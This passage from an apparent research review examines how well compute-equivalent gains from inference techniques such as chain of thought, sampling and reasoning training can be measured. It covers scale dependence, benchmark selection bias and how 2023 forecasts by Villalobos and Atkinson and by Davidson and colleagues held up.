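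Fitting a curve to released models can also attribute the effects of better data to compute, as happened with Epoch AI's curves for reasoning models. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points, and the better data in newer models adds another 10. The curve appears to rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a technique that adds 10 points appears equivalent to 3.2 times the compute instead of 10 times.

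Better data and methods can change scores a lot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the exam questions in MMLU, although the two models used about the same training compute. The article collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls, and their error bars run from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

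The slope of capability against training compute can change within a few years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year. If that rate held in both periods, each tenfold increase in compute accompanied a gain of about 13 points in the first period and 24 in the second. A technique that adds 10 points would then be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5.8 on the earlier curve and by 2.6 on the later one.

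The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that the measurement is partly circular. Reasoning models use far more inference compute, so a curve that includes them already reflects some of the substitution of inference compute for training compute that it is supposed to measure. The same problem affects MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed score halves every two months. When a reader objected that later models are more likely to have reasoning training, the author suggested that the comparison might be improper if those models replace training compute with inference compute. Correcting for this is hard because, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes, developers usually publish accuracy without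 the inference compute used to achieve it.

Researchers can avoid relying on the curve by comparing models directly, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Some conclusions also hold even if the slope is wrong. If the curve is a straight line, a technique that adds 20 points is equivalent to twice as many orders of magnitude of training compute as one that adds 10, whatever the slope. Researchers can therefore still use a doubtful reference curve to rank techniques on one benchmark, but not to determine how much training compute each one replaces.

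### From one task to another

Gains from voting and chain of thought varied enormously between benchmarks, and so do gains from other techniques. With few-shot prompting (showing the model a few solved examples), a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters beat a 13-billion-parameter version on two benchmarks, a gain of about 2x in parameter count. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the same 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter version, a gain of more than 26x.

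Even the order of the benchmarks by size of gain differs between developers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's models had a larger gain from reasoning on OTIS Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's models had a larger gain on MATH. With its longest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

Some of the variation is predictable, which is the main argument for using results from one task to estimate another. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simple mathematical model of a system that draws several answers and uses a reward to choose among them. In this model, more samples are a better use of compute than more training if the reward is accurate and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Snell and colleagues' results on the hardest questions fit this pattern, as does Ruiloba Portilla's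 comparison of the two gpt-oss models. In that comparison, the larger model gained more per extra token mostly on the harder benchmarks, while the smaller one gained as much or more on easier ones.

How well a system can check its answers matters just as much. Monte Carlo tree search gave similar gains in Hex and chess, which have exact rules and a definite winner, but no advantage on written maths solutions judged by a learned scorer. A rate from one task is therefore most useful for tasks that are about as hard for the model and can be checked as reliably. An average across unlike tasks may not describe any of them.

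### From small or old models to the frontier

Most experiments on replacing training compute with inference techniques used models far smaller than today's best, so applying their results to the largest models assumes that a technique's gain doesn't depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption for training methods. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions accounted for this.

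In one experiment, researchers started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the components and the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

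They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Loss above the irreducible minimum falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its training compute. At the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the extrapolated advantage is about 77-fold.

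Gundlach and colleagues extended the calculation to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' recipe | 352 |
| From that recipe to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| All changes together | 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude, and their size depends on the scale of training. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress together might amount to a factor of about 20.

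A compute-equivalent gain is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured. Gundlach and colleagues replace it with a function, f(C), that gives the gain for each amount of training compute C. Suppose an inference technique has a gain of 10 for a model trained with 10²² operations. If the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches about 140 at 10²⁵ operations. If it shrinks at the same rate, it falls to about 0.7, and a gain below 1 means the technique makes the model worse. An experiment at 10²² operations alone can't distinguish these cases.

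Gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, which the researchers assume are always half as efficient. For inference techniques, the equivalent choice is whether to let the plain model write out its steps. The baseline in the PaLM experiments could not do so.

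The experiments are small. The largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train by the 6ND formula, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by nearly five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent up or down, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version with somewhat different numbers, calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that the dependence on scale might change with scale. The study also does not cover post-training or the effects of better data.

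Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the effect may be larger than the study suggests. Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts models a fixed gain of 2, but the article cites one estimate of 7 at 10²² operations and another of 20 at 10²⁰, both rising with compute. Other methods may become less useful at scale, and the article cites evidence that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but does more harm than good as compute grows.

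Both works mainly concern pre-training loss, and no one has measured such a function for reasoning training. Forethought expects the gain from reasoning training to grow with scale, because reinforcement learning can reward success only if the model sometimes succeeds. For prompted chain of thought in PaLM, the effect of scale depended on the task. Chain of thought did not improve the 8-billion-parameter version's performance on GSM8K, but Davidson and colleagues report that on a set of questions about sport it helped that version more than making the model nine times as large would have.

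Some gains hardly depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes layer normalization, a method of stabilising training, as helpful in both the small networks of 2016 and modern models. Gadre and colleagues found that the penalty for overtraining also stays about the same as models grow. Ruiloba Portilla's data offer some support for this pattern in reasoning models too. The score gained per additional token fluctuated from one half-year to the next but showed no consistent rise or fall.

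Even when slopes are stable, newer models can need far fewer tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27 per cent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million eight months later. A rate that compares models released at different times can therefore be off by almost a factor of ten in tokens unless it accounts for this improvement in efficiency.

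### How researchers choose their cases

Davidson and colleagues describe a less obvious selection effect than researchers choosing benchmarks that suit their technique. A compute-equivalent gain can be estimated only from papers that also report results for larger models without the technique. Researchers are more likely to include that comparison when it makes their method look good, which happens when larger models barely improve on the benchmark. The highest published gains may therefore come from benchmarks where extra training helps little.

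RETRO shows how much the choice of dataset can matter. In their summary, Davidson and colleagues give a gain of more than 43 and note that it was lower on other datasets. If the two datasets with almost no improvement are counted as gains of 1, the geometric mean over all four is only 4 to 5, whichever of the two results (8 or 17) is used for the remaining dataset. A reader who saw only the best result would overestimate the typical gain about tenfold.

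A weak baseline also raises the published gains. In one case, models wrote their own programming puzzles, solved them and trained on the solutions that passed an automatic check. The gain was more than 22, but the comparison was with models that had no fine-tuning for programming. Davidson and colleagues say the gain would be smaller against a more competitive baseline. Benchmarks are also biased towards questions with checkable answers, which raises the published gains further. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias in its estimate for reasoning models.

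Other choices make the published gains too low. Some estimates are lower bounds, and Epoch AI points out that estimates of inference scaling often consider only longer reasoning and leave out the benefit of sampling several answers. Researchers also publish disappointing results, such as those for tree search.

Davidson and colleagues argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative when combined. Random errors do tend to cancel, but a preference for favourable benchmarks biases most papers in the same direction, so adding more papers of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that use compute-optimal models from one family and benchmarks chosen in advance.

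### The 2023 estimates in hindsight

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models existed, as did Davidson and colleagues, so their estimates can be tested against later results. The table covers statements that were specific enough to check.

| Expectation in 2023 | Evidence since then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one order of training compute takes somewhat more than one order of inference compute | About 0.8 to 1.3 orders for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a tenfold gain, and 1.16 orders of tokens on GPQA Diamond | Consistent |
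| Developers will overtrain models that they deploy widely | Parameter counts are falling by 42 per cent a year relative to the compute-optimal number | Correct |
| Chain of thought and search mostly help tasks with many dependent steps | Reasoning helps most in maths and programming, and hardly at all on about a tenth of benchmarks | Largely correct |
| Versions that use a lot of inference compute won't be available at scale | Developers sell reasoning models to the general public | Wrong |
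| Overtraining can match Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute | The corrected loss formula rules this out | Probably wrong |
| There may be no much better way to choose among answers than voting or taking the top-scoring one | *FineVerify* gained 20 points on a task where voting gained almost nothing | Probably wrong |
| With cheap checking, sampling can replace three orders of training compute | Experiments cover only part of this range | Untested |

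The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Villalobos and Atkinson based their rule on estimates for overtraining, pruning, board games and repeated sampling, and had none for chain of thought. The newer figures come from reasoning models, so they show that the rule also happened to work for a technique nobody had measured when it was written, but they neither confirm nor refute the rows behind it. Some of the agreement could also come from comparing models from different families and from assuming a relation between model size and training compute.

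The prediction about availability failed. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep the inference compute of widely used models low and to reserve expensive versions for internal use or a few customers. Companies did shrink their models, as predicted, but then sold reasoning models that use much more compute per answer. Falling prices help explain why this was affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

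Reasoning models were more an omission from the 2023 table than a failed prediction. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* divides the ways of using inference compute into parallel attempts, step-by-step refinement, and internal scaling, in which a model adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the task. In 2023, researchers had curves for parallel attempts and for search in games, but none for internal scaling, which became the most widely used of the three. An estimate of what all known techniques could save was therefore bound to become outdated, even if every figure in it was correct.

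The prediction for sampling when answers are easy to check is the boldest, and later work has tested only part of it. In an Oxford thesis, Bradley Brown (2025), who was first author on *Large Language Monkeys*, reports that with automatic checking, Llama 8B outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o on every task in the study. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4o, but if it took as much as the 2 × 10²⁵ that Davidson and colleagues assume for GPT-4, sampling replaced at least 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, about half of the three that Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

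If the span grows with scale as predicted, a model with 100 times the training compute would have a span of 4.5 orders of magnitude in training compute and 7.5 in inference compute, or about 30 million attempts at each problem. *Large Language Monkeys* used 10,000 attempts per problem, about 3,000 times too few to test this prediction. Extra search couldn't bring AlphaProof's early versions up to the final version's level, which is discouraging.
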